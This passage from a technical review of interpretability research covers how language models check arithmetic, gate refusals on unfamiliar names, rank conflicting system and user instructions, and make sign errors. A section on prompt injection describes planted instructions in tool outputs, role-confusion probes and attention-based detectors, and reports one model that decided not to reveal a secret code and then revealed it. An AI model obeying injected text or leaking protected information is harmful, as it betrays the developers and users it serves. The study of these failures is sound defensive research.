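The order matters because information in a transformer moves only upward through the layers. A head in layer 12 can read what earlier layers wrote at previous tokens, but not what layer 22 wrote there. The researchers worked around this limit in Qwen2.5-1.5B by taking the residual stream after layer 22 at the first digit of the sum and adding it to layer 1 at the second digit. Accuracy on repeated mistakes started at 12% and improved by around 81%, apparently in percentage points. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3-Mini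 also improved greatly, and Llama-3.2-3B improved less.

A pair of solutions counted as correct only if the model rejected the flawed one and accepted the sound one. If the researchers altered both runs, a general push toward answering "invalid" can't explain the gain. The gain suggests that the correct sum was useful information the check normally lacked.

When a mistake is repeated, the consistency heads correctly detect that the numbers match. The correct sum contributes little or nothing to the verdict, rather than contributing and being outweighed. Simply strengthening the heads that compute the sum would not help, because their results would still arrive too late. The study covers only additions of single-digit numbers, and larger models may check them differently.

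### Rival heads in long chains of steps

In their study of long reasoning problems, Li and colleagues claim that internal mechanisms truly compete, and their design allows a closer look at which attention heads take part. In one task, up to 50 people each flip a coin or leave it alone, and the model must say which side ends up showing. With 50 people, 78.6% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's errors came from writing the wrong person's name in the next step, rather than from losing track of the coin. They therefore compared ten correct and ten wrong predictions at the point where the model writes a name.

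Near the output, the same heads promoted both the right and wrong names. In two late heads that contribute strongly to the answer, the wrong name had an average rank of 2.5 among all tokens, and the right name 4.3. Largely the same late heads wrote correct answers on other inputs, so they can't be the competing mechanisms. Agarwal and colleagues found something similar for misplaced signs, discussed in a later section.

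Earlier in the network, apart from a few heads needed for every prediction, the heads whose removal most reduced the probability of a wrong name were almost entirely different from those that mattered for a right one. Removing any one of four heads that contributed to wrong names raised the probability of the correct name by about 0.6 on average. The effect also appeared in 100 new errors, and most of 300 correct predictions stayed correct after the removal. The correct names varied, so removing the same head each time can't have supplied them. After the removal, 14 of the 15 most important heads were the same as in predictions that were right from the start.

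It is less clear what the removed heads do. Three of the four are in the first layer, where a head has access only to the token embeddings, so these three can hardly be computing a wrong answer about which person comes next. They may instead pass misleading information to the mechanism that retrieves the name, in which case removing them corrects that mechanism's input rather than suppressing a competing answer. Path patching could distinguish between these possibilities.

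Li and colleagues built an automatic version for use during generation. When the model is uncertain about a token, a separate 0.5-billion-parameter network selects three heads from a short list. The method removes each head in turn and takes a majority vote on the results. Average accuracy over the seven tasks rose by 6.8 points in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by 5 to 6 points in Phi-3 and Llama-3-8B, and from 80.5% to 82.1% in Qwen3-8B.

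Forbidding the model's original token and sampling another did much worse, so a second guess alone doesn't explain the gains. Choosing heads from the list at random also did worse. But the selecting network had learned from examples that showed which removals produced the right token, so some of the information behind a correction may come from that network. The tests that removed one fixed head are therefore better evidence about the model itself.

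Llama-3-8B failed every time it multiplied a three-digit number by a six-digit number, even when the researchers gave the correction method the exact location of every error. This resembles GPT-2 XL's failure at addition, but Llama may still have the skill. More than 90% of its errors were picking the wrong digit to multiply next or shifting a partial result by the wrong number of places, and one such mistake left uncorrected makes the product wrong.

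## Declining to answer against recognising a name

In the counting and arithmetic errors, every candidate was an attempt at the answer. A model can also say that it doesn't know, which is sometimes the right response. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, comes to either attempt an answer or say it doesn't know. Refusal here means declining for lack of knowledge, not because a request is harmful.

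The researchers trained a second network, with 30 million features, to imitate the model's MLP layers. Features are units that are mostly inactive and often respond to a single recognisable concept. An attribution graph is a diagram of how the features active on one prompt raise or lower each other and the output. The imitation is imperfect, so the graphs are only hypotheses about the original model. The researchers then tested these hypotheses by changing features in that model.

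### A refusal that is on by default

Claude declined to say which sport Michael Batkin plays because it had no information about anyone of that name. The graph for the first word of its apology has one pathway in which features related to sport push toward the name of a sport, and another in which a group of "can't answer" features pushes toward "I apologize". Features that are active in any conversation between a user and an assistant directly activate the "can't answer" group, so refusal is the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the refusal, and they also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.

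When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for the basketball player activate "known answer" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" group, and the model outputs "Basketball".

The error occurs when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Several "known answer" features were active, though less than for Jordan, and they inhibited the refusal, so the model made a plausible guess from Karpathy's field. For Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, none of these features were active, and the model replied that it couldn't name a paper.

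| Question about | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | Strengthen "known answer" | The model names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Josh Batson | Strengthen "known answer" | The model gives an invented answer, and the effect grows with the strength |
| Michael Jordan | Inhibit "known answer" | The model sometimes replies with words such as "Hypothetical" |
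| Michael Jordan | Activate "unfamiliar name" | The model still doesn't refuse |
| Andrej Karpathy | Inhibit "known answer" substantially | "Can't answer" becomes more active, and the model eventually refuses |

Most of these results fit the proposed circuit. But the interventions had to be quite strong compared with the features' normal activity, so Lindsey and colleagues infer that they have found only part of the mechanism.

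"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes four questions in this format, and only the one about Karpathy produced an error without intervention. That case shows that such a circuit can cause an invented citation, but not how many invented citations it causes. Across the whole study, which covers many other behaviours, the graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the published cases come from these successes.

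### A gate and not a sum

The "known answer" features act as a gate by reducing the activity of the "can't answer" features, which produce the refusal, rather than by adding to the logit of a rival word. A simplified version of this mechanism needs three quantities: *b*, the default input to the "can't answer" features; *k*, the inhibition from recognising the name; and *g*, the lead that a guess would have over a refusal if the "can't answer" features were inactive.

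activity of "can't answer": r = max(0, b − k)
lead of the refusal over the guess = r − g

With invented values of *b* = 3 and *g* = 1.5, the three kinds of name come out as follows.

| Name | k | r | Lead of the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0 | 3 | +1.5 |
| Familiar, but fact missing | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Very familiar | 4 | 0 | −1.5 |

Doubling the output of the "can't answer" features restores the refusal in the second row, where 2 now exceeds 1.5. It has no effect in the third row, where their output is zero. If recognition only added to the guess's logit, the refusal features would stay active, and a large enough multiplier would always produce a refusal. A gate might also explain why activating the "unfamiliar name" features didn't make the model refuse to answer about Jordan, since the inhibition could have been large enough to offset the extra input.

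The model still sums competing contributions at the output. On the question about Batkin, the refusal outweighs the features that favour naming a sport, and the gate determines how much the refusal contributes to the sum.

How well the Karpathy error meets the four premises of a competition account depends on what counts as the right answer. If the right answer is the title of a real paper, the presence premise fails, assuming the model had no title to recall. Lindsey and colleagues assume this, but one wrong title doesn't prove it. If the right answer is an admission of ignorance, the mechanism for it existed and received its usual input, but recognition of the name inhibited it. The presence premise is then met only partly, or not at all if the inhibition was complete.

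Refusing and answering meet the rivalry criterion because different features drive them. But the recognition features contain no paper title, so something else supplied "ImageNet". Similarly, the copy-suppressing head L10H7 contains no alternative to the word it suppresses. If the strength of recognition settled whether the model refused, the decision criterion is also met, at the gate upstream of the logits. The last intervention in the first table supports this, and also that the control criterion is met, subject to the reservation about the intervention's strength.

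The model made this error because it lacked the title and because the recognition signal suppressed an available "I don't know" response. Weakening that signal can therefore restore the response, but it cannot supply the title.

### Known and unknown names in Gemma

Earlier work had already found that smaller models separate familiar from unfamiliar names. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. Using sparse autoencoders, they found one feature that responded to known names of all four types, such as the song "Yellow Submarine", and another that responded to unknown ones, such as "Turquoise Submarine".

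Adding the unknown-name feature's vector to the residual stream made the 2-billion-parameter chat model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. It could also make the model refuse a question about a well-known player. Preventing every component from writing in that vector's direction greatly reduced refusals. Adding the known-name vector reduced them only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

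The same features also affected recall. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-name vector, heads that fetch facts about a name attended to that name less, and when they added the known-name vector, the heads attended to it more. Recognition may therefore control recall of the answer as well as refusal, much as a false statement in the prompt seems to weaken recall of a named subject.

However, the added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream itself. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, reproduced the steering result in the same model, raising refusals on 400 questions from 33% to 79%. They then set the unknown-name feature, only at the name, to a value near the top of its normal range. Refusals rose by 1.5 percentage points, within the margin of error. Setting the feature far beyond that range at the same place raised refusals by 12 points.

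They also paired questions about known and unknown names. The model refused 27.7 points more often when the name was unknown. Copying the unknown-name feature's ordinary value from the unknown-name questions into the known-name ones reproduced 12% of that gap, or about 3 points, and copying the known-name feature's value reproduced 5%. Neither effect was clearly different from zero. These two features track familiarity, and strong enough interventions on them can force a refusal, but at their normal strengths they have little effect on whether Gemma refuses. The interventions on Claude were also strong, so it is similarly doubtful whether they show what its features do at normal strengths.

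Che and Li got better results with a broader signal, the average difference between activations on known and unknown names. They copied the value along this direction from one question into another. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the value for an unknown name into a question about a known one reproduced 89% of the gap in refusals, but the reverse copy removed only 7% of it. In Gemma, the figures were 27% and 61%. Llama's signal was nearly sufficient for a refusal but hardly necessary, perhaps because other positions carry the same information or later components compensate. Something like a recognition signal does affect refusals in both models, but it doesn't control them alone.

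### Recognising a name without having the fact

The Karpathy case depends on a model recognising a name without knowing the facts it is asked about. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested this distinction in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Measures of their activations separated well-known names from real but obscure ones with scores of 0.96 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. Separating correct from invented answers about well-known names was much harder, although a probe reached 0.93. Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature that distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but it scored only 0.73. Models therefore seem to contain some information about whether an answer will be right, but a refusal that depended mainly on whether the name was familiar would not use it.

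### Models that answer by default

Unlike Claude, Qwen3-1.7B seems to answer by default and refuse when a question gives a recent date. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked it 784 questions, and it refused 147. All 147 were about events after its training data ended, and nearly every question of that kind names a year. On 153 obscure questions about earlier events, the model was wrong about two thirds of the time and never refused. The obscure questions don't quite rule out a gate like Claude's, because one typical example is about the Academy Awards, a familiar topic that might itself switch off a refusal.

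Kazei could also make this model begin every reply with the words of a refusal by pushing its activations in one direction. Only about a third of those replies went on to refuse, while the rest went back to answering. The proportion of refusals was the same when the opening words were written for the model and its activations were left unchanged. The direction therefore controls how a reply begins more than whether the model treats the question as one it can't answer. Pushing the activations in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers and left the originally correct answers intact.

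Defaults differ even among models of similar size. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked models about invented places such as Norlandia. A probe on Gemma 2 2B separated invented from real subjects perfectly, yet the model made up an answer about 70% of the time. Llama 3.2 1B refused every question about an invented subject in a small test, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B refused 40%. In four models of up to 9 billion parameters, the direction that detected invented names was nearly perpendicular to the one that raised the logits of refusal words. Galeone and colleagues conclude that detecting and refusing are separate computations. But the angle doesn't rule out that one gates the other, because a signal can inhibit refusal features without pointing toward refusal words.

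Results from the largest open model tested give the account little support. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, found a feature in Qwen3.6-27B that separated known from unknown names with a score of 0.81, but steering it did not make refusals better match what the model knew. Removing 200 features at once clearly made answers about known names worse, raising incorrect ones from 62% to 77% and reducing correct ones from 8% to zero.

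### An additive account of the same choice

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, instead describe competition between answering and refusing at the model's output. They gave ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters questions with no available answer, such as questions about a passage that omits the necessary fact. Before the model wrote anything, they subtracted the logit of the most likely refusal opening from that of the most likely answer opening. The answer opening had the higher logit on 27% of the unanswerable questions. In their account, components that favour answering act earlier in the network, and those that favour refusal act later but are often too weak to overcome the earlier components' effect.

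The ablations by Nguyen and colleagues only partly fit the idea that components favouring refusal compete with components favouring answering. If they compete, removing one side should help the other. Removing the components that favour refusal did mostly move models toward answering. But removing those that favour answering also moved models toward answering, and more strongly. In that case, 31.7% of decisions flipped from refusing to answering and only 3.4% flipped the other way. Nguyen and colleagues had selected these components because they favoured answering more on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, so they may carry information about whether an answer exists. That would make them more like Claude's "known answer" features than like components that push toward answering regardless of the question.

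Strengthening the refusal components up to threefold cut unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it raised needless refusals from 32.0% to 41.5%. The models refused more often but did not get much better at distinguishing questions they should answer from those they should decline.

### After further training

Further training can undo a model's refusals. *SEAT* (2025) describes Llama3-8B-Instruct confidently answering questions it had previously declined, after ordinary fine-tuning on new facts. The model's activations also stopped separating questions it could answer from those it couldn't. If recognition controlled whether the model declined, it would fail in this way, though the two changes could also be separate effects of the same training.

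Models can also lose refusals on questions that don't involve names. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, could cut refusals on unanswerable mathematics problems by more than 80%. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable largely restored the refusals.

Training can also damage recall without involving refusal. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model that learned unfamiliar facts became about 15 percentage points less accurate on familiar facts left out of the training. Training on only familiar facts caused no such drop. If a model invents more answers after training, it may therefore have lost facts, its refusal may have weakened, or both.

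## Conflicting instructions from system, user and quoted text

A model also has to choose between conflicting instructions from different parties. The developer of an application writes a system message, which might tell the model to answer only in English. A user may then ask for French, and a web page the model opens may contain an instruction that neither the developer nor the user wrote. The model receives all of this text as one sequence of tokens, with special markers called role tags showing where each party's text begins and ends.

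In the Memo-Trap test, a memorised phrase could override a single instruction. When two instructions conflict, which one the model should follow depends on who gave it. A competition account therefore needs a mechanism that favours an instruction because of its source.

### The intended order

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed an order of priority for instructions, which they called the instruction hierarchy. They trained models to follow lower-priority requests that fit the higher-priority ones and to ignore those that conflict, according to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026). *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) reports that this made GPT-3.5 Turbo more robust to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the model will read.

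OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave, including whose instructions take priority. The 2024 version put OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer, the user and the output of tools. Models were also supposed to treat instructions inside quoted text, attached files and tool outputs as information, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. OpenAI announced the current version in October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It keeps the same order among OpenAI, developers and users, according to Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both.

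To apply the order of priority, a model needs to know what the user wants done with a text as well as how the text is tagged. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks when a company will release its next product. If the user wants a summary of new emails, the model only has to report the question. If the user wants the model to reply to them, the question becomes a request, which may conflict with a system message that forbids sharing project details.

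### Forbidden facts

*Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang et al., 2023) studied how Llama-2 chat models obey a prohibition. The system message told the model to answer truthfully in one word and forbade a particular word. The user's message was an unfinished statement such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". The model could follow both instructions if the forbidden word was "Florida", but not if it was "California", the correct answer. Both instructions came from the system message, so the study shows how a model applies a prohibition but not how it ranks instructions from different sources.

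In the 7-billion-parameter model, forbidding the right answer lowered its odds more than a thousandfold on average, compared with forbidding a wrong one. Lowering the right token's logit by about 7 without changing any other logit would have the same effect. The average covers only prompts on which the model was more than 50% confident of the right answer when another word was forbidden. It also excludes prompts on which forbidding the right answer cut its odds less than a hundredfold, so it describes cases chosen for a strong effect. The model was probably still recalling the fact when it avoided saying it, since it was confident of the answer when another word was forbidden, and the two prompts differ only in the forbidden word.

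To find the components responsible, Wang and colleagues split the final residual stream into 1,057 outputs: 1,024 from attention heads, 32 from MLP layers and one from the embedding. They copied each output from the run where the prompt forbade the right answer into the run where it forbade a wrong one, held the other outputs fixed, and measured the change in the right answer's odds. They then copied components cumulatively, starting with those that had lowered the odds most. The top 35 (28 heads and 7 MLP layers) reproduced the whole average effect. It took 36 and 34 components in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, although those models have more components.

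Copying all 1,057 components has the same total effect as copying 35, so the contributions of the other 1,022 must roughly cancel out. Some components near the bottom of the ranking do make the forbidden answer more likely. No single component dominates, as even the strongest head reduces the odds by a factor of only about 2.3.

The 35 components also work in different ways. The strongest head gives 57.1% of its attention to the forbidden word and tends to lower the logit of whatever word it attends to, much like L10H7 in GPT-2. The head ranked twelfth gives the forbidden word only 0.04% of its attention. A head ranked well outside the top 35 attends to the forbidden word more than the twelfth does and more strongly suppresses the words it attends to, but it has almost no effect on the answer. Wang and colleagues could not fully explain what determines where even one of the suppressing heads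 attends, and concluded that the model relies on messy heuristics.

This variety makes it hard to describe the outcome as one mechanism beating another. The suppressing components have the same effect, but nobody has shown that they compute it the same way. They also depend partly on recall, because the main suppressing heads attend to the forbidden word more when it is the right answer. And the model doesn't need a component that computes the wrong answer. If it would otherwise rank "Football" first, followed by variants of that word and then "Tennis", forbidding "Football" usually makes it answer "Tennis".

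The clearest evidence for competition came from a fault in these heuristics. Some heads could suppress the right answer just because it appeared elsewhere in the system message, even though a different word was forbidden. In one example, the right answer's probability fell from 96.3% to 17.7%, below that of a wrong answer. When the strongest suppressing head's output was replaced with its output from the unaltered prompt, the right answer became the most likely again, at 37.3%. Doing the same for three heads and four MLP layers raised it to 94.3%. These components normally lower the answer's score, so they probably weren't the source of the answer. The researchers produced the same fault in the 13-billion-parameter model but not in the largest, whose heads they had examined less closely.

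### How often the system message wins

In behavioural tests, models differ widely in how they prioritise instructions from different sources. A 2025 study by Geng and colleagues, which Zeng builds on, found that models often ignored the system message but readily followed an instruction that the user's message attributed to an expert or a majority.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON and answering in plain prose. Each model followed the instructions at least 94% of the time when there was no conflict. When the system message gave one instruction and the user gave the other, the models followed the system message between 10% (Llama-3.1-8B) and 96% of the time.

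The researchers also put both instructions in the user's message to measure the effect of the system message itself. Compared with this baseline, placing an instruction in the system message raised compliance with it by 45 percentage points in Gemma-4-31B and by 20 in gpt-oss-20b. It lowered compliance by 29 points in Llama-3.1-8B, so Llama is sensitive to where an instruction comes from, but in the opposite direction from the one intended.

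Even Gemma-4-31B stops prioritizing the system message over the user's in long conversations. Kariyappa and Suh gave it a system message that said to answer only in English, and later had the user ask for French. Compliance with the system message fell from 61.7% when one exchange separated the two instructions to 0% when eight did. Yet when they asked the model whether the user's latest message conflicted with a higher-priority instruction, it almost always answered correctly.

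Training can help models handle these conflicts better. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on such conflicts to raise GPT-5-Mini's average score over 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. Some current models also resist standard attacks well. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool outputs contain planted instructions, Kariyappa and Suh found that attacks succeeded against Gemma-4-31B 3.69% of the time, and rarely against GPT-5.3 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Attackers who adapt to a model's responses succeed more often than attackers do in fixed tests like this one.

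### Attention to an inserted instruction

Attention heads may help explain why prompt injections succeed. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) measured how much attention the last token of a prompt gives to the original instruction in five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. When the accompanying text contained a competing instruction, certain heads shifted attention from the original instruction to the inserted one. The types of attack that succeeded more often also shifted more attention away from the original instruction.

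The researchers selected heads with 30 generated sentences, each with and without an inserted instruction. A head qualified if its attention to the original instruction differed clearly between the two versions:

(normal mean − 4 standard deviations) > (attack mean + 4 standard deviations)

About three of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B (0.3%) qualified. The selected heads' average attention separated attacks from normal inputs in two other datasets with scores of 0.97 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance.

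The attention shift may not cause attacks to succeed, even though it detects them well. Hung and colleagues measured attention but did not change it, so the shift could result from an earlier step in which the model treated the inserted text as a legitimate request. The heads would then be attending to what the model treats as its instruction, as they do on normal inputs.

The shift is also less general than it first appeared. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) tested the same five models on AgentDojo, where the planted text sits inside long tool outputs. The detector's average score fell to 0.57. In Qwen2-1.5B, 41.7% of heads gave the user's instruction a larger share of their attention during an attack. A classifier that could use shifts in either direction scored 0.94 on average after training on AgentDojo. Attention therefore still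 changes during an attack, but it does not move uniformly from the old instruction to the new one. The test had only 51 samples, and the direction of the shift was unstable in many individual heads.

### Who the model registers as speaking

Attention heads can favor the higher-priority instruction only if the model keeps track of who wrote what. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, used linear probes to test whether it does. They placed each passage of ordinary web text in turn inside the tags for the system, the user, the model's reasoning, its reply and a tool's output. The words were the same in every version, so the probes could learn only what the tags change in the model's activations.

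The researchers then applied the probes to a conversation in gpt-oss-20b. The model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags and 83% with no tags. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. They also tested user messages inside tool tags, the situation that prompt injection exploits. Across four models of about 20 to 120 billion parameters, these messages still scored 76% to 88% as user text and never more than 20% as tool output.

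These scores also predicted behaviour. Ye and colleagues framed one planted command in many different ways and measured how strongly the model represented it as the user's. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest-scoring group and 70% in the highest-scoring group. The framing might also have influenced the model in other ways, so changing the activations without changing the text would be a stronger test.

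The probes may also have learned a direction that responds to both tags and style. Their training data was web text, which doesn't sound like a user or a tool, so nothing in it forced the probes to separate the two effects. The true source could still be readable in another direction, even when this one indicates the wrong speaker.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues used a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to predict, just before the model answered, whether it would follow the system message or the user. The probe was 97% accurate, compared with 80% for predictions based only on the type of instruction, its wording and which side had asked for what. This doesn't show that the model represents the system message as having priority, because a model about to follow the user will contain some sign of that choice whether or not it represents such a priority.

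Their steering experiment gives more evidence about whether the model tracks the source of an instruction. They averaged the directions from four probes, one for each of four conflicts, and added the result to the residual stream at layer 12. Among coherent answers, compliance with the system message rose from 13.2% to 53.0%. For two of the conflicts, bulleted against numbered lists and one greeting against another, it exceeded 65% whichever option the system message requested. A vector that simply favoured bullets could not have done that, so the model must carry some information about which instruction came from where. For the other two, JSON against plain text and past against present tense, steering worked only when the system message requested one particular option, so the vector may just have favoured that option.

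### An outweighed priority or an unmarked source

A model may follow an instruction from the wrong party for two different reasons. It may have represented the correct order of priority, but a stronger signal, such as the recency or insistence of the other instruction, outweighed it. Or it may have misread planted text as the user's from the start, in which case no mechanism used the source to favour the right instruction, and there was no competition. If source information acts as a gate, as recognising a name seems to do for Claude's default refusal, misreading the source could leave the priority mechanism inactive.

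Three tests would help to tell these apart:

| Test during a failure | If the priority was outweighed | If the source was never marked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Train a probe on text whose style and tags vary independently, then read the planted text | The probe finds the true source | The probe finds no source, or the imitated one |
| Correct only the source signal at the planted text | Little changes, because the signal was already right | The model follows the right instruction |
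| Strengthen the components that favour higher-ranking sources | The model follows the right instruction, whatever it says | The planted text may benefit too |

None of these published studies has run all three. For planted text that imitates a user, the probe results of Ye and colleagues support the second diagnosis, subject to the probes' blind spot. For open conflicts between system and user in Llama-3.1-8B, the steering results suggest that the model at least partly marks the source of an instruction, but this is not the same as representing which source has priority. A model that follows an instruction less often when it comes from the system may never have learned that system instructions take priority, in which case the priority was missing rather than outweighed.

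Zeng tested whether conflicting instructions directly oppose each other in the same model. For 120,000 prompts with two conflicting instructions, Zeng added up what the attention heads contributed from each instruction to the first word of the reply. When one instruction came from the system and the other from the user, their contributions pushed in opposite directions only 25.6% of the time, and the system's instruction was on the winning side in 10.9% of those cases. This measure is narrow, because two instructions can both support a common opening word such as "The" and conflict only later. Still, the result gives little reason to assume that every failure involves visible opposition between the two instructions.

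The written reasoning of newer models suggests that the cause of failure varies. Kariyappa and Suh classified failures by the first step that went wrong: the model missed a relevant instruction, ranked the instructions wrongly, or reached the right decision in its reasoning but violated it in its answer. With no intervening conversation, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's failures on formatting instructions came mostly from wrong ranking, but in longer conversations it increasingly overlooked the system's instruction. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on safety instructions, its answer mostly violated a correct decision. In one failure of this kind, a model wrote in its reasoning that it must not reveal a secret code, then included the code in its answer. Such cases are the most promising place to look for competing mechanisms because the correct priority was available to the model. However, written reasoning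 is not a record of a model's activations, and nobody has yet traced what overrode the decision.

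## Errors made by the machinery that also gives right answers

The same components may produce both a model's right answers and its wrong ones, as with the arithmetic neurons that support both 158 and 168. When a model states the right decision and then violates it, there may therefore be no separate faulty mechanism to suppress, though the failure naturally suggests that a second mechanism took over. The most detailed evidence for this explanation is the study of sign errors by Agarwal and colleagues.

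### One wrong sign

A model expanding a determinant must alternate the signs of the terms. In the example from the first section, Qwen-2.5-72B wrote a minus before the third term instead of a plus. Integration by parts leads to similar errors because each use of the rule ∫u dv = uv − ∫v du can put a minus inside a bracket that already has one in front. A model may then expand −2(xeˣ − eˣ) as −2xeˣ − 2eˣ, when the last term should be +2eˣ.

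Agarwal and colleagues gave both tasks to five open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters: Phi-4, Mistral-Small, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. They kept wrong solutions in which the first wrong value had the right size but the wrong sign. For comparison, they took correct solutions in which the model had written the same kind of sign correctly. This gave 1,528 errors and 1,725 correct cases.

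They used 1,000 of these cases to choose layers and design the tests. Before measuring anything on the other 2,253, they recorded six predictions for each model, most with a numerical pass mark. Of the 29 predictions they could score, 23 passed. Four of the six that did not pass were about Gemma, where the chosen layers were not the most important ones.

The determinant problems follow the format of *LinAlg-Bench* (2026), on which GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also made sign errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro made none, so the strongest current systems may no longer make them.

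### The sign appears late, right or wrong

The researchers replayed each solution up to the token before the sign and used the logit lens to track the written sign's lead over the other sign across layers. They counted an error as confirmed if this lead was at least 2 logits at the last layer. Depending on the model and task, the lead peaked in the last quarter of the network in 70% to 100% of confirmed errors. It usually peaked there for correct signs too, except in Gemma's determinants, where it did so for only 36%. The other four models also solved 48 plain subtraction problems, all correctly, and the lead peaked in the last quarter for every answer. Late peaks therefore come with writing a sign, whether or not the sign is right.

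The confirmation rule makes the pattern look cleaner than it is, because it excludes the close calls, where a competition would be most evenly balanced. In Mistral, 95% of confirmed determinant errors peaked late, but only 52% of all held-out determinant errors did. Some replays also failed to reproduce the original choice. The models wrote their solutions at temperature 0, so the written sign should lead on every replay, but in Gemma it led in only 66 of 126 held-out determinant errors.

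A late peak also doesn't show that the sign was determined late. The lens measures only how far the residual stream favours one sign token over the other. If an earlier layer encoded the third term as the fourth, the late layers would process that input correctly and write the wrong sign, and the lens might show nothing until they did. Agarwal and colleagues argue that an error inherited from earlier layers would be visible in the middle of the network, but the lens would show it there only if those layers already stored it as a difference between plus and minus.

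### Layers that always push toward minus

Direct logit attribution traced the sign mostly to a few late MLP layers in each model except Phi-4, where many layers contributed. Largely the same layers contributed to right and wrong signs, but their roles differed between models. The table gives the average push toward minus on determinants, in logits, with negative numbers meaning a push toward plus.

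| Layer | Plus, wrongly | Plus, rightly | Minus, wrongly | Minus, rightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer 75 | +0.72 | +1.02 | +1.74 | +1.72 |
| Llama, layer 79 | −2.99 | −3.38 | +1.13 | +2.76 |
| Gemma, layer 58 | +0.98 | −2.30 | +2.18 | +4.56 |

Qwen's layer 75 pushes toward a minus sign regardless of which sign the model writes, and Agarwal and colleagues call such a layer a stamp. Llama's layer 79 is an amplifier, which strengthens whichever sign is already ahead. An amplifier can widen the margin of an error but can't start one, because something earlier must have put the wrong sign ahead.

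The researchers found no layer that always pushes toward plus. They suggest that models learn to favor a minus because written mathematics marks negative results ("−67") but usually leaves positive ones bare ("67"). They haven't tested this explanation on training text, but two findings fit it. Wrongly written minus signs outnumbered wrongly written plus signs by 1,037 to 491. Layer 78 in Qwen, another stamp, also pushed toward minus before instruction training, and that training made the push roughly 40% to 60% stronger.

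Layer 77, which lies between Qwen's two stamps, pushes hardest for the written sign when that sign is a plus. Agarwal and colleagues call it a rescue layer because it can save a correct plus from the stamps. These layers compete over plus and minus, which resembles the rivalry that a competition account requires, but either side can be right. About half of Qwen's determinant errors (104 of 206) were wrongly written plus signs, and in those cases the stamps supported the right answer and the rescue layer opposed it. In the first batch of determinant errors, layer 77 added an average of 1.12 logits to the wrong sign's lead, more than any other MLP layer.

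Gemma's layer 58 fits the shared-machinery account less well. When Gemma wrote a plus, this layer favoured the correct sign, even when that was minus. This is some evidence for presence, the first premise of a competition account. But when Gemma wrongly wrote a minus, the layer also favoured minus, though only about half as strongly as when minus was right. The difference could also arise if the correctly solved problems were easier.

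### Reversing the push

To test whether these layers cause the errors, the researchers built a "minus direction" from the model's output weights. They subtracted the weights for the plus token from those for the minus token, adjusted for the final normalisation and scaled the result to unit length. Calling that direction *d*, they changed a layer's output *h* at the sign position:

new *h* = *h* − α(*h* · *d*)*d*

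A dose α of 1 removes the layer's push along this direction. A dose of 3 reverses it, turning a push of 1 into −2. The main results use a dose of 3 at two late layers, so they show the effect of reversing a contribution rather than just removing it, as with the negative multiplier on the memory head for capitals. In Llama, among 163 held-out determinant errors where the written sign led on replay, a dose of 1 changed 14 signs and a dose of 3 changed 71.

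At a dose of 3, the intervention changed between 4% and 93% of held-out errors in which the model had written a minus. The highest figure, for Llama on integration by parts, comes from only 14 cases. A random direction of the same size changed 1 of 923 errors, which rules out general damage as the cause. Nine of Llama's 42 changes on determinants turned a correct sign into a wrong one, so the procedure had probably marked some correct signs as errors.

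The researchers also ran the intervention on correct answers. The next table combines both batches of cases.

| Model | Determinants: wrong minus changed | Determinants: right minus changed | Integration: wrong minus changed | Integration: right minus changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
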